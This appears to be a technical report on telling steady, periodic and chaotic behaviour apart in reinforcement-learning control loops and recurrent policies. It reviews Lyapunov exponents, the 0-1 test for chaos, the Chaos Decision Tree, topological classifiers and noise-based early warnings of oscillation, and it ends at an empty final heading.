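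The reward alone also doesn't determine whether a policy settles. On the cart tasks, SAC and TD3 converged under the same reward that left Dreamer V3 wandering. Andrejev reports a similar contrast within one algorithm, SAC, which he trained to keep a pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down. A policy trained with a penalty on the squared angle kept the pendulum up, but moving around the vertical in a way that he calls chaotic. When the penalty was instead the largest exponent over the last quarter of a second, the policy caught a falling pendulum at 15 degrees and eventually reduced its swing to ±0.01 degrees. The squared-angle penalty is very weak near the target. At 0.01 radians it is one ten-thousandth of its value at 1 radian, so a policy can leave small motions uncorrected and lose almost no reward.

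### Gaits as limit cycles

A walking robot is supposed to cycle. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines stable walking as a limit cycle in which the same sequence of footfalls and lift-offs repeats every period. One can test a gait's stability by recording the state once per cycle, for example whenever a particular foot lands. The function P that maps each recorded state to the next is the Poincaré return map. A periodic gait corresponds to a fixed point of P, so the eigenvalue test for an equilibrium applies to it, with a stride in place of a tick.

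*HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a simulated hopping robot and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, both controlled by policies trained with reinforcement learning. A neural network was trained to compress the state at each footfall into a few variables and to predict those variables at the next footfall. This compressed map predicted which disturbed states would return to the gait in the full simulation. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce gaits with a usable basin of attraction, even though the exponents on the walker tasks are positive.

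Two studies looked for the order of movements within such gaits. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) recorded 5,000 steps of a TD3 policy that ran well on HalfCheetah, another version of the cheetah task. They projected the states onto a plane and grouped them into clusters, choosing the number of clusters that made the next cluster most predictable from the present one. This gave ten phases, most of them little more than one step long. For each of nine phases, most transitions led to just one or two other phases. At the end of the sixth phase, in mid-air, the robot went straight back to the first phase 276 times and took a detour through four further phases 244 times. Before a detour, it leaned further back and its pitching speed had a stronger influence on the torques.

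The motion is thus repetitive without being strictly periodic, but the counts are not enough to tell whether it is a limit cycle or chaotic. If short and long laps alternated perfectly, the gait would be a limit cycle with a period of two laps. If tiny differences in pitching speed determined whether each lap was short or long, the gait could be chaotic, much as the fold in the tent map sends neighbouring points to different places. The positive exponents for TD3 on the Control Suite's cheetah make chaos plausible, but they come from a different policy and a different version of the robot.

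In a follow-up with ten seeds per robot, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) scored how regularly the phases follow each other. The score is the probability of leaving a phase at the next step times the probability of moving to its most common successor, averaged over all phases. HalfCheetah scored 0.846, the four-legged robot Ant 0.462 and the two-legged Walker2D 0.023.

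Walker2D's low score could reflect long phases rather than disorder. If every phase lasts m steps on average and always leads to the same successor, both probabilities are 1/m and the score is 1/m². A perfectly ordered gait with phases averaging 6.6 steps would therefore score 0.023. Yasui and colleagues found that Walker2D spends the most time in each phase. Their second measure ignores steps within a phase and measures how steadily transitions rotate in one direction. On this measure the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.756 for HalfCheetah, 0.670 for Ant and 0.476 for Walker2D. The Walker2D policy dragged one leg like a rod while the other pulled, kicked and landed, a gait that its reward evidently allowed.

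### Limit cycles in a policy's memory

A policy's memory can cycle, just as the movement of the body it controls can. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in policies for mazes and simple video games, in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. In the maze task, the agent saw only the nine cells around it on a ten-by-ten grid. Each time it reached the goal, the simulator returned it to the start but left its memory intact, so the agent could learn the route over several attempts. They tested three kinds of network with memory (a basic recurrent network, a gated one called GRU and a newer design called Mamba) and two training methods, PPO and an evolutionary search.

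After a few attempts, the agents repeated the same route, and their memory traced a closed curve once per attempt. The memory's values at the start and end of an attempt differed by about 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues estimated Lyapunov exponents by comparing pairs of runs with slightly different states over 1,000 steps. The exponents were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. In a sampled loop, a negative exponent is consistent with either an equilibrium or a cycle, so the evidence for a cycle is the closed curve.

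The restarts help to create these cycles by occurring at regular intervals. If each tick shrinks the gap between two memories to 0.9 of its size under the same observations, a 20-tick attempt shrinks it to 12 per cent. Any two memories then converge to the same repeating sequence, whatever the network computes. Li and colleagues prove the general result for contracting networks with periodic input.

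To test whether the cycles merely reflected the input, Li and colleagues replayed the observations from one attempt to 100,000 random memory states. Most of the stable cycles that appeared were "ghost orbits", which produced actions that would not have led to those observations, so a real agent would leave them. Only a few clusters of cycles produced the right actions, and untrained networks had none. The valid cycles also carried useful information. When they gave an agent only the parts of the memory most closely tied to its route, the typical time to settle on the best route fell from about 250 steps to about 50.

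In most tasks, the memory returned to its original cycle after random noise disturbed it at one moment. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with many moving objects. All the tasks had restarts, so the results don't show whether the memory of a robot that runs continuously would settle into a cycle, an equilibrium or chaos.

### Whether unpredictable motion is dangerous

Young and Pugeault regard chaos as a safety defect. Every real sensor has some error, so nobody can predict the position of a chaotic walker's legs more than a few dozen steps ahead or guarantee its worst-case reward. In their tests of SAC on Walker Walk, tiny changes in the starting state led to far lower total reward in some runs, although the average was good. In their humanoid tests, SAC's unstable motion often ended in a fall.

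However, long-run behaviour can be regular even when individual runs are not. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show this with the logistic map, s(t+1) = m·s(t)·(1 − s(t)). At chaotic values of m, two runs with nearly equal starts soon diverge, but the share of time they spend in each part of the interval settles to the same distribution. Similarly, two copies of a walker may be at opposite points in their stride after 60 steps while both walk at the right speed. In measurements of Dreamer V3, the pole's position was chaotic but the reward was not.

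This regularity has limits. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of returns varies smoothly with the starting state, but the proof assumes some noise or incomplete observation, which they note can fail in a fully deterministic, fully observed system. They also describe a chaotic system in which one run reaches the goal and another that starts almost identically fails. Long-run averages are of little use in such a system if the first failure ends the run.

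Another argument in favour of instability comes from *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded policies for keeping a robot in states with large positive open-loop exponents. These measure how fast a small disturbance would grow if the policy's commands did not react to it. Young and Pugeault's studies use closed-loop exponents, which include the policy's reaction. When rewarded only for large open-loop exponents, a simulated triple pendulum swung up and balanced. When also rewarded for forward speed, a hopper and a walker moved upright, whereas with the speed reward alone they bounced and scooted along the ground.

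The open-loop and closed-loop exponents can have opposite signs on the same motion. Near the upright position, and in suitable units of time, a pendulum's angle obeys θ̈ = θ + u, where u is the torque. With u fixed, the largest exponent is +1. With the policy u = −2θ − 2θ̇, the equation becomes θ̈ = −θ − 2θ̇, and the exponent is −1. An upright robot necessarily has a high open-loop exponent because it can fall, and a good policy makes the closed-loop exponent low. The results of Shah and colleagues therefore do not justify closed-loop chaos.

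The size of a chaotic motion matters more for safety than its Lyapunov exponent. Suppose the error in a robot arm's joint angle follows the tent map, scaled to stay between 0 and 0.01 degrees. Its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, more than four times that of Dreamer V3 on Walker Walk, but the arm can still hold a full cup without spilling. If the error ranges up to 30 degrees instead, the exponent is unchanged, but the arm spills the drink. A safety test should therefore check how much the variables that the task restricts can vary, such as a humanoid's torso height, and whether that range includes values that mean it has fallen.

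Chaos makes that range harder to establish from a few good runs. An undisturbed periodic gait repeats the same states, so a walker that completes one full cycle without falling will also complete the next. A chaotic gait keeps reaching new combinations of posture and speed. If one stride in a thousand leads to a fall, and strides are roughly independent, the walker has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 strides but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000.

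## Telling the regimes apart from a finite record

The terms steady, periodic and chaotic describe what a loop does in the limit of infinite time. A loop can take arbitrarily long to converge to an equilibrium, and a Lyapunov exponent is an average over an infinite run. A record of 1,000 ticks therefore can't establish on its own which regime a loop is in. A motion that has not repeated by then could be a cycle of 1,001 ticks, and a motion that looks irregular could still settle at an equilibrium. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated players who learn from experience in randomly generated games. Some players' strategies fluctuated for a long time in a way that looked chaotic, then suddenly settled at a fixed point.

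Anyone who names a regime from a finite record assumes something about the behaviour after the record ends. How safe that assumption is depends on the record's length, noise and sampling rate.

### Two loops that look alike after 200 ticks

The tanh loop with one tick of delay starts to oscillate at g = 1. Suppose one copy has g = 0.98, another has g = 1.02, and both start with an error of 0.001. Small errors change by a factor of √g per tick, so after 200 ticks the factor is g^100, which is 0.13 for the first copy and 7.2 for the second. The largest errors are then about 0.00015 and 0.008. A test that requires an error below 0.01 after 200 ticks passes both copies, although the second will eventually oscillate with an amplitude of 0.28.

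The oscillation reaches half its final amplitude at around tick 500 and 90 per cent at around tick 630. At fifty ticks a second, the oscillation takes more than 12 seconds to develop, but the test lasts only 4. The time it takes to develop is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold. At g = 1.002, the final amplitude is about 0.09, and the loop takes more than 4,000 ticks to reach it.

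The trend in the peaks is more informative than their size. Over each six-tick cycle, the peaks shrink by about 6 per cent at g = 0.98 and grow by about 6 per cent at g = 1.02, so a few cycles of a noise-free record are enough to tell the two apart. Random sensor error of 0.01 would hide this trend for the whole 200 ticks.

A larger starting error also helps. With a starting error of 0.5, the amplitude after 200 ticks is about 0.03 at g = 0.98 and 0.28 at g = 1.02, a difference even a poor sensor can detect. This works because the loop has a gradual onset. In a loop with a subcritical onset, a large starting error can set off a sustained oscillation even though the equilibrium is stable.

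### Lyapunov exponents from short runs

A Lyapunov exponent estimated from a short run can be positive without chaos. Take two walking robots with identical gaits on flat ground, whose headings differ by a hundredth of a degree. The sideways gap between them grows in proportion to time, so the true exponent is zero. If a gap grows to T times its initial size in T ticks, though, the estimate is

ln(T)/T

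For a run of 1,000 ticks, this is about 0.007. It is 0.0046 if the gap grows a tenth as fast, and 0.0092 if it grows ten times as fast.

Young and Pugeault's 2024 exponents for trained policies also came from runs of 1,000 steps. Dreamer V3's exponent of 0.161 on Walker Walk is 23 times the bias of 0.007, so the bias can't explain it. The smallest positive exponents are much closer to the bias. Dreamer V3's 0.0149 on Cartpole Swingup is about twice the bias. Among their 2026 results, PPO's 0.010 on Humanoid Run is about one and a half times the bias expected in a 1,000-step run, and SAC's 0.003 on Humanoid Walk after fine-tuning is less than half of it. Neither paper includes this comparison, and it doesn't prove that any of the values is wrong. In the 2024 study, the same procedure gave zero for the systems without control, which suggests that the bias was small at least there.

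Longer runs can show whether the gap grows exponentially or in proportion to time. If it grows in proportion to time, the estimated exponent falls to 0.0038 at 2,000 ticks and 0.0009 at 10,000. If it grows exponentially, the estimate levels off. Discarding the first half of a 1,000-tick run takes less computation. Between ticks 500 and 1,000, a gap that grows in proportion to time doubles, so the estimate from the second half is ln(2)/500, or about 0.0014.

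A loop that is slowly starting to oscillate can also look chaotic. At g = 1.02, two copies of the delayed tanh loop that start near zero separate at a rate of 0.0099 per tick for the first 400 ticks, and both stay bounded. These are signs of chaos, but the loop settles into a regular oscillation. Temporary amplification causes a similar error over shorter times. The linear loop from the discussion of equilibrium checks, with both eigenvalues at 0.9, can enlarge a deviation 39-fold in ten ticks. The estimated exponent is then +0.37 per tick, although the true exponent is ln(0.9), or about −0.11. The estimate stays positive for about sixty ticks.

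Weak chaos can take far longer to show. In *Probing Hamiltonian dynamics by means of the 0-1 test for chaos*, Romero-Bastida, Olivares-Robles and Braun (2009) simulated a frictionless ring of 32 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. At low energy, the estimated exponent fell towards zero for about ten million time units, as it would in a regular system, then levelled off at about 0.0000018. They attribute the change to the motion leaving a regular region of its state space. The bias formula gives 0.0000016 at ten million time units, so an exponent this small would have been hard to detect much sooner in any case.

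Even a correct exponent doesn't always distinguish rest from a cycle in a sampled loop. Baron and Galla (2026), in *The disordered logistic map*, coupled thousands of logistic maps at random and plotted the sign of the largest exponent across parameter settings. When they added a strong uniform coupling, some settings with a negative exponent led to rest and others to a repeating cycle. A plot of the values that one component visited over time showed the difference.

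### The 0-1 test for chaos

Both ways of computing an exponent so far need a simulator or the loop's equations, since they compare runs from nearly identical starts. A log from a real robot contains only one run. For this case, Gottwald and Melbourne (2009), in *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos*, describe a test that needs only a single recorded variable φ, such as a joint angle, at N successive ticks. It has four steps:

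1. Pick an angle c at random and compute two running sums, called translation variables:

   p(n) = Σ φ(j)·cos(jc), q(n) = Σ φ(j)·sin(jc), for j from 1 to n

2. Compute the mean-square displacement M(n), which is the average over all starting ticks j of

   [p(j+n) − p(j)]² + [q(j+n) − q(j)]²

   for n up to N/10. Then subtract the part that comes from the record's average value φ̄:

   D(n) = M(n) − φ̄²·(1 − cos nc)/(1 − cos c)

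3. Compute K_c, the correlation between D(n) and n. It is close to 1 if D(n) grows in a straight line.
4. Repeat for about 100 values of c and take the median. This is K.

The pair (p, q) is the position of a point that turns through the angle c at every tick and then moves forward by φ. If φ is constant, the point goes round in a ring. If φ is periodic, the point usually traces a bounded pattern, so D(n) stays bounded and K is near 0. If φ is chaotic, the step lengths vary irregularly and the point wanders off, with a mean-square displacement that grows in proportion to time, and K is near 1.

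The median is necessary because a few angles give the wrong answer. The delayed tanh loop's cycle repeats every six ticks, so an angle of 60 degrees matches its period exactly. At that angle the steps add up instead of cancelling, and the point moves away in a straight line even though the motion is periodic. Gottwald and Melbourne also draw the angle c only from between 36 and 144 degrees, to avoid other problems near 0 and 180.

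Gottwald and Melbourne (2009) prove in *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos* that, with probability one, the test gives 0 for periodic and quasiperiodic motion and 1 for sufficiently chaotic motion. Motion is sufficiently chaotic if, for example, the correlation between readings decays exponentially with the time between them. The quasiperiodic case also requires the recorded variable to depend smoothly on the state. The theorem applies to an infinitely long, noise-free record.

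The test also doesn't distinguish rest from oscillation, which is the most common question about a control loop. K is near 0 for the delayed tanh loop's steady oscillation, and a noise-free loop that settles at its target does not give 1 either. Checking how much the variable still moves, as the jitter flag for the Franka arm does, is a better way to tell the two apart.

### Where the 0-1 test goes wrong

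Taking readings too often makes chaos look regular. For the Lorenz system, Gottwald and Melbourne got K ≈ 1 from 5,000 points taken every 0.05 time units, but K ≈ 0 even from 100,000 points taken every 0.005 units.

Each angle c tests for motion at one frequency, equal to c/360 times the sampling rate if c is in degrees. Suppose a robot's motion contains almost nothing above 10 Hz and the log has 1,000 readings a second. Only angles below 3.6 degrees then correspond to any motion, so practically every random angle gives K_c ≈ 0, and the median K_c is also near 0. At 30 readings a second, all angles up to 120 degrees are useful. At least half of the angles are useful if the sampling rate is below four times the highest frequency in the motion, so Tempelman and Khasawneh (2019), in *A Look into Chaos Detection through Topological Data Analysis*, sample at between two and four times that frequency.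 Downsampling a ten-second log from 1,000 Hz to 30 Hz leaves about 300 of its 10,000 points, so the length of a record in seconds matters more than its number of points.

Noise causes the opposite error, because random steps also make the point wander. In Tempelman and Khasawneh's simulations of the Lorenz system, the test gave ambiguous results for periodic motion when the noise amplitude was about 1 per cent of the signal's, and consistent false alarms above about 3 per cent. K depends on how steadily D(n) grows, not on its size, so a tiny amount of sensor noise around an almost motionless joint can also give a value near 1. In their tests of the logistic map at parameters close to 3, where the motion is at or near an equilibrium, a little noise was similarly enough to cause a false alarm. A policy that draws its actions at random adds its own noise, which the test can't distinguish from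 chaos.

Gottwald and Melbourne reduce false alarms by adding a fast oscillation to D(n), which lowers the correlation unless D(n) grows strongly. With 5,000 points, this helped considerably at a noise level of 10 per cent. But weak chaos also makes D(n) grow slowly, so the change hides it as well. They consider this trade-off unavoidable in any test for chaos. Another remedy is to record the system at a setting where its motion is known to be regular, measure how fast the noise alone makes D(n) grow, and subtract that growth from D(n) for later records. This works only if the noise stays about the same.

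Weak chaos is hard to detect in a short record, even without noise. The logistic map becomes chaotic at a parameter of about 3.57. With the parameter 0.001 above that point, 2,000 readings gave K = 0.027, which would suggest regular motion. Gottwald and Melbourne recommend computing K for records of increasing length, because its trend distinguishes weak chaos from regular motion even while K is small.

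The result also depends on which variable is measured. Romero-Bastida and colleagues put one mass a hundred times heavier than the others into a strongly chaotic ring of 128 masses. With 100,000 readings, K was 0.95 for the heavy mass's momentum but 0.28 for its position, which changes so slowly that it was oversampled. When they took readings a tenth as often over a run ten times as long, K for the position rose to 0.61.

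Very large systems are the extreme case. A ring of 300,000 masses joined by perfectly linear springs moves regularly, but its motion combines so many frequencies that it looks random for a long time. From 200,000 readings of the heavy mass's momentum, the test gave K = 0.86, a false sign of chaos. By extrapolating from smaller rings, Romero-Bastida and colleagues estimate that it would take 3.8 million readings for K to fall to 0.5. With nonlinear springs the same system is chaotic, but the test gave K = 0.003 from the position, and they estimate that it would take more than a trillion readings to correct that error.

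They used an older version of the test, which fits a slope to the growth on logarithmic axes, so the exact numbers could differ with the correlation version. Their rings are also Hamiltonian systems, which conserve energy. Most robots have friction and settle onto an attractor, so testing them should usually take far fewer readings. But no fixed number of readings is enough for every system.

### The Chaos Decision Tree

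In *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2019) tried to correct for noise and oversampling automatically. Their Chaos Decision Tree uses four stages to label a record as stochastic (random), periodic or chaotic.

The algorithm first tests for randomness with permutation entropy. Three successive readings can come in six orders, from steadily rising to steadily falling, and permutation entropy measures how evenly the possible orders occur in a record. The algorithm compares this entropy with that of copies scrambled to preserve some of the record's statistical properties but remove the effect of any deterministic rule. If the record's entropy lies within the range of the copies' entropies, the algorithm labels the record stochastic and stops.

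Otherwise, the algorithm filters out noise and checks for oversampling. It divides the record's total range by the average change from one reading to the next. If the result exceeds 10, it drops every other reading and checks again. For a smooth wave, the limit of 10 corresponds to 20 readings per cycle. A robot shaking at 10 Hz in a 1,000 Hz log has 100 readings per cycle, so the algorithm would halve the rate three times. Finally, it applies a less noise-sensitive version of the 0-1 test, with a cut-off for K that depends on the length of the record.

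Toker and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated records of 10,000 readings each, and its labels were almost always correct for most systems. Accuracy fell for some systems when the noise was strong. The algorithm recognised chaos in the Lorenz system in 97 of 100 records when the noise's standard deviation was 20 per cent of the signal's, but in only 36 when it was 40 per cent. It correctly labelled all 35 recordings from real systems, though 30 of them came from one type of electronic circuit. It often labelled one simulated map with built-in noise as chaotic, and Toker and colleagues warn that it may label short records of weak chaos as periodic.

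Much shorter records are harder to classify. *Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (Lillo, Livieri and colleagues, 2021) uses 59 quarterly values for each bank. By default, the algorithm uses the order of eight successive readings. There are 40,320 possible orders, but a record of 59 readings contains only 52 groups of eight, so Lillo and colleagues used groups of five. They then tested the algorithm on simulated series from a noisy one-variable model. The model can be chaotic in one region of its parameters, and outside that region its noise-free version settles at a fixed point or a two-step cycle. The table gives the percentage of series that the algorithm labelled chaotic when the record contained every step.

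| Readings | Chaos possible, low noise | Chaos possible, high noise | No chaos, low noise | No chaos, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 70 | 61 | 9 | 38 |
| 295 | 98 | 96 | 18 | 71 |
| 590 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 81 |
| 1,180 | 100 | 100 | 35 | 86 |

At the high noise level, the algorithm labelled about a third of the 59-point series from the chaotic region random. When the record contained only every third step, as happens when a bank makes decisions monthly but reports quarterly, it labelled 85 per cent random at the high noise level and almost 90 per cent at the low one. In a chaotic system, skipping steps removes much of the visible connection between one reading and the next. With 1,180 readings, the algorithm labelled only 2 to 6 per cent of the series random, even when steps were skipped.

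In the last two columns of the table, the other error, classifying a non-chaotic series as chaotic, becomes more common with every increase in record length. Lillo and colleagues report a rate of 35 per cent for long records with low noise, although they also write that the error never happens in that case. Longer records probably increase the error because they give the test for randomness enough data to detect the model's deterministic rule, so the algorithm passes the record on to the 0-1 test, where the remaining noise looks like chaos. The algorithm could misclassify a steady control loop with noisy sensors or actions in the same way, and a longer log would not help.

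Toker and colleagues themselves say that only a noise-free computer model can settle whether a system is chaotic, by running it repeatedly from almost the same starting state. Developers of a learned policy often have such a simulator. Comparing these runs is more reliable than classifying one recorded run, as long as the simulator reproduces the delays and gains of the real loop.

### Rules that treat everything unsettled as chaotic

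Large simulation studies often use a simpler rule. Sanders and colleagues ran their games for up to 500,000 steps and checked for convergence every 10,000. If each component of the players' strategies had varied by less than 1 per cent, they recorded a fixed point. If the strategies kept returning to within 0.1 per cent of the same values at regular intervals, they recorded a limit cycle. They classified a run as chaotic if it had met neither condition by the end.

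The third label is thus assigned by default rather than by measurement. It includes transients that outlast the run, cycles too long for the check to recognise, and quasiperiodic motion that never lines up with the ticks. In a real log, it would also include any regular motion with more than 0.1 per cent noise. Sanders and colleagues report that transients could look chaotic for all practical purposes and that distinguishing chaos from limit cycles sometimes required very long simulations. They considered such cases rare, and their main result only required them to determine reliably whether the players converged to a unique fixed point. They also computed Lyapunov exponents, which indicated that most of the unsettled motion was chaotic.

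A convergence rule can also err in the other direction, as the 200-tick check of the delayed tanh loop did at g = 1.02. Percentage tolerances cause a separate problem when the target is zero. At g = 0.98 the error keeps changing sign as it shrinks, so its variation never falls below 1 per cent of its size, and the rule would never classify the loop as settling.

### Topological methods for sparse records

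Logs from real machines often have missing readings, but the 0-1 test and permutation entropy are designed for evenly spaced ones. Several recent methods use the shape of the record instead. Antosh, Das and Thyagu (2026), in *Topological Feature Extraction of Scanty Time Series Data*, treat a graph of the record as a landscape with slowly rising water. A pool appears at each valley, and when two pools meet at a peak, the one with the higher bottom counts as ended. Each pool therefore has a starting level and an ending level. A periodic record repeats the same few pairs of levels, while the pairs from a chaotic record are scattered. Losing readings at random changes these levels only slightly, as long as enough readings remain near each valley and peak.

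They tested this on the Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a nonlinear spring, pushed periodically. For each of 251 strengths of the push, they simulated 3,000 readings and deleted 70 per cent at random, leaving 900. They reduced each record's pairs of levels to five numbers and trained three standard classifiers to label the record periodic or chaotic. All three classifiers averaged above 90 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, where each part of the training data serves in turn as the test set.

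Even after the deletion, the records still had about 24 readings per period of the push, down from about 79, over 38 periods. A log with only five or six readings per cycle would lose many of its peaks. Antosh and colleagues also tested the classifiers on new settings, but these lay halfway between neighbouring training settings. The test therefore shows that the classifiers can handle intermediate settings within one system whose regimes are already known, but not that they would work on an unfamiliar robot.

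An earlier method from the same group works without the order of the readings. Antosh, Das and Thyagu (2024), in *Characterization of dynamical systems with scanty data using Persistent Homology*, plot the measured states as points and let a ball grow around each one. As the balls merge, they enclose holes, which later fill in. A periodic orbit produces large holes that last a long time. From 600 points on a Duffing cycle that repeats every three pushes, they found three long-lived holes and 13 short-lived ones. Because there is no obvious cut-off between the two kinds, they trained a classifier to separate them. They then used both kinds to track the change from periodic to chaotic motion. The method requires measurements of the system's state variables, such as position and speed, whereas the other methods need only one variable.

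Tempelman and Khasawneh applied the same idea to the 0-1 test. They turned the path of the point (p, q) into an image showing how often the point visited each place, and scored the image by the levels at which its valleys appear and merge. Scores were about 1.3 to 1.4 for periodic motion and usually about 0.8 for chaotic motion. Noise at about 3 per cent of the signal's amplitude changed the scores much less than it changed K, but the scores were less sensitive to weak chaos. In one weakly chaotic range of the Lorenz system, the score settled near 1.05, which is closer to the periodic scores than the usual 0.8.

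Neither the topological score nor the 0-1 test could classify what Tempelman and Khasawneh call partially predictable chaos. In this regime, nearby runs separate but stay within a narrow band around a nearly repeating path, so they remain correlated long after the usual prediction horizon. Both methods gave a periodic result with 5,000 readings, but values between periodic and chaotic with a million. A gait that keeps its rhythm but varies slightly and chaotically from stride to stride would be an example. For safety, the width of the band probably matters more than whether the motion is classified as periodic or chaotic.

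### Errors by method

| Method | What it confuses | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Error below a limit at the end of a run | slow growth with convergence | longer runs, larger starting errors, the trend in the peaks |
| Sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent | proportional or temporary growth with chaos; rest with a cycle in a sampled loop | longer runs with the early part discarded, a plot of the values visited |
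| 0-1 test | oversampled or weak chaos with regular motion; noise with chaos; rest with oscillation | two to four readings per cycle of the fastest motion, longer clean records, a reference record of regular motion |
| Chaos Decision Tree | short chaotic records with randomness; noisy regular motion with chaos | about 1,000 readings or more for the former; less noise or repeated simulator runs for the latter |
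| "Not settled, so chaotic" | long transients, quasiperiodic motion and noise with chaos | longer runs, a separate test for chaos |
| Topological classifiers and scores | weak or partially predictable chaos with periodic motion | many readings per cycle, labelled examples from the same system on both sides of the threshold |

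## Estimating how close a steady loop is to oscillation

The tanh loop with one tick of delay is steady at both g = 0.5 and g = 0.98, but a 5 per cent rise in gain would make only the second one oscillate. Labelling both loops steady is correct but doesn't show how close each is to oscillating. Small random disturbances can reveal this. Uneven friction, sensor errors and a policy's own random actions constantly disturb a real loop, and the effects fade more slowly as the loop nears the threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down.

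### Noise in the delayed loop

Close to the target, the delayed loop with noise follows

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1) + w(k)

where w(k) is a fresh random nudge with variance σ² at each tick. The eigenvalues have modulus √g, so a nudge takes 2 ticks to halve at g = 0.5 and 69 ticks at g = 0.98. Near the threshold, many old nudges are still present when a new one arrives, so the error varies more.

Let V be the variance of x, and C the average product of two successive errors. Multiplying the equation by x(k) and averaging gives C = V − gC, so C = V/(1 + g). Squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives V = V + g²V − 2gC + σ². Substituting for C gives

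V/σ² = (1 + g) / [(1 − g)((1 + g)² − 1)]

The variance grows without limit as g approaches 1, because its denominator contains the factor 1 − g. The motion also becomes more rhythmic, and its power spectrum, which shows how the variance is distributed across frequencies, develops a peak whose height grows roughly as 1/(1 − g)². The table gives that height relative to the flat spectrum of the noise.

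| Gain g | Ticks for a disturbance to halve | V/σ² | Height of spectral peak | Period at the peak (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 7.3 | 140 | 6.2 |
| 0.98 | 69 | 34 | 3,400 | 6.0 |

At 50 ticks per second, the peak for g = 0.98 is at 8.3 Hz and is about 0.16 Hz wide at half its height, compared with 0.8 Hz for g = 0.9.

A log of the loop at g = 0.98 therefore shows an oscillation with a period of about six ticks, although the equilibrium is stable and the oscillation would die out without the noise. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (2026) calls such motion quasi-cycles and lists their growing amplitude and regularity among the warning signs of a Hopf bifurcation.

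The distribution of the errors helps distinguish a quasi-cycle from a limit cycle. A quasi-cycle's amplitude wanders and often drops close to zero, so over a long record the errors follow a bell curve. A limit cycle spends most of its time near its extremes. Kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its tails, is 3 for a bell curve and 1.5 for a sine wave. In *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities*, Radhakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the pressure in a gas combustor and found that the pressure's kurtosis fell from about 3 to 1.5 as the combustor began to oscillate.

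High variance can mean that the gain is either too high or too low. In the delayed loop, V/σ² is lowest at a gain of about 0.46 and rises on both sides. It is 7.3 at g = 0.9 and also at g = 0.077, where the policy corrects so weakly that errors accumulate. The correlation between successive errors, C/V = 1/(1 + g), distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.53 at the higher gain and 0.93 at the lower one.

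This correlation is a common warning sign, but it can rise or fall before onset. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) says that it rises if the critical eigenvalues lie at an angle below 90 degrees and falls if the angle is larger. The delayed loop reaches its threshold at 60 degrees, yet its correlation falls from 0.67 at g = 0.5 to 0.51 at g = 0.98. The rule works for eigenvalues that move straight outwards, but in this loop the angle widens as g rises.

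### How long a record has to be

Fitting g directly avoids some of these ambiguities. One regresses each error on the two before it and reads g off the second coefficient. The size of the nudges cancels out, so the estimate does not require knowing σ. For a record of n ticks, its standard error is about

√((1 − g²)/n)

At g = 0.98 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.014, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.01 and includes g = 1. With 400 ticks, an interval centred on 0.98 just excludes 1, but the fitted value varies from record to record, so about half of all 400-tick records would still fail to exclude it. An 80 per cent chance of excluding g = 1 requires nearly 800 ticks, or 16 seconds at fifty ticks a second. The required length is roughly inversely proportional to 1 − g, so a loop ten times closer to the threshold needs a record about ten times longer.

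The formula becomes less accurate near the threshold. At g = 1 it gives an error of zero, which is impossible for a finite record. It assumes the record is much longer than the time a disturbance takes to die out, but at g = 0.98 a disturbance halves only about three times in 200 ticks. Estimates of g from short records also tend to be too low, by roughly 2/n, which makes the loop look further from oscillation than it is.

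Measurement error in the log has a larger effect in the same direction. Suppose the true gain is 0.98 and the recording adds independent errors whose variance is a tenth that of x. The regression then converges on a gain of about 0.81, and a longer record does not remove the bias. The errors inflate the variance of the readings but do not change the average product of readings from different ticks, so a fit that uses only those products avoids the bias.

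### Loops with several variables

Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026) extend this regression to several measured variables in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*. They fit the matrix that best predicts all the variables at one reading from their values at the previous one, then compute its eigenvalues. To get error bars, they draw 1,000 random matrices consistent with the uncertainty of the fit and look at the spread of the results.

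One of their simulations takes the amplitude equation with an abrupt onset from earlier in this report, adds noise, and moves a parameter slowly towards the threshold. As the parameter approached the threshold, the real part of the estimated eigenvalues rose towards zero. The correlation between successive readings also gave a clear warning, but only the matrix fit could show that the coming change was an oscillation, because its eigenvalues formed a complex pair. Far from the threshold, the fit sometimes failed to detect the rotation.

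In another simulation, one variable changed about a hundred times faster than the other, and the usual warning sign was misleading. The eigenvalue closest to zero moved away from zero, as if the system were becoming more stable, while a second eigenvalue moved towards zero from far away. The two met shortly before the threshold and formed a complex pair, whose real part then crossed zero.

The delayed loop does something similar at low gain. Its eigenvalues are 0.89 and 0.11 at g = 0.1, and 0.72 and 0.28 at g = 0.2. The slowest disturbance fades faster at the higher gain, although the loop is closer to oscillation. The eigenvalues meet at g = 0.25, and a slower recovery means a smaller margin only beyond that point. Tracking only the largest eigenvalue would therefore suggest that the margin grows over the first quarter of the way to the threshold.

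More variables require more data. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so the matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries to estimate, and more if commands are delayed. Hobden and colleagues also warn that a slow drift in the system can look like an extra stable eigenvalue.

### Predicting the onset and its type

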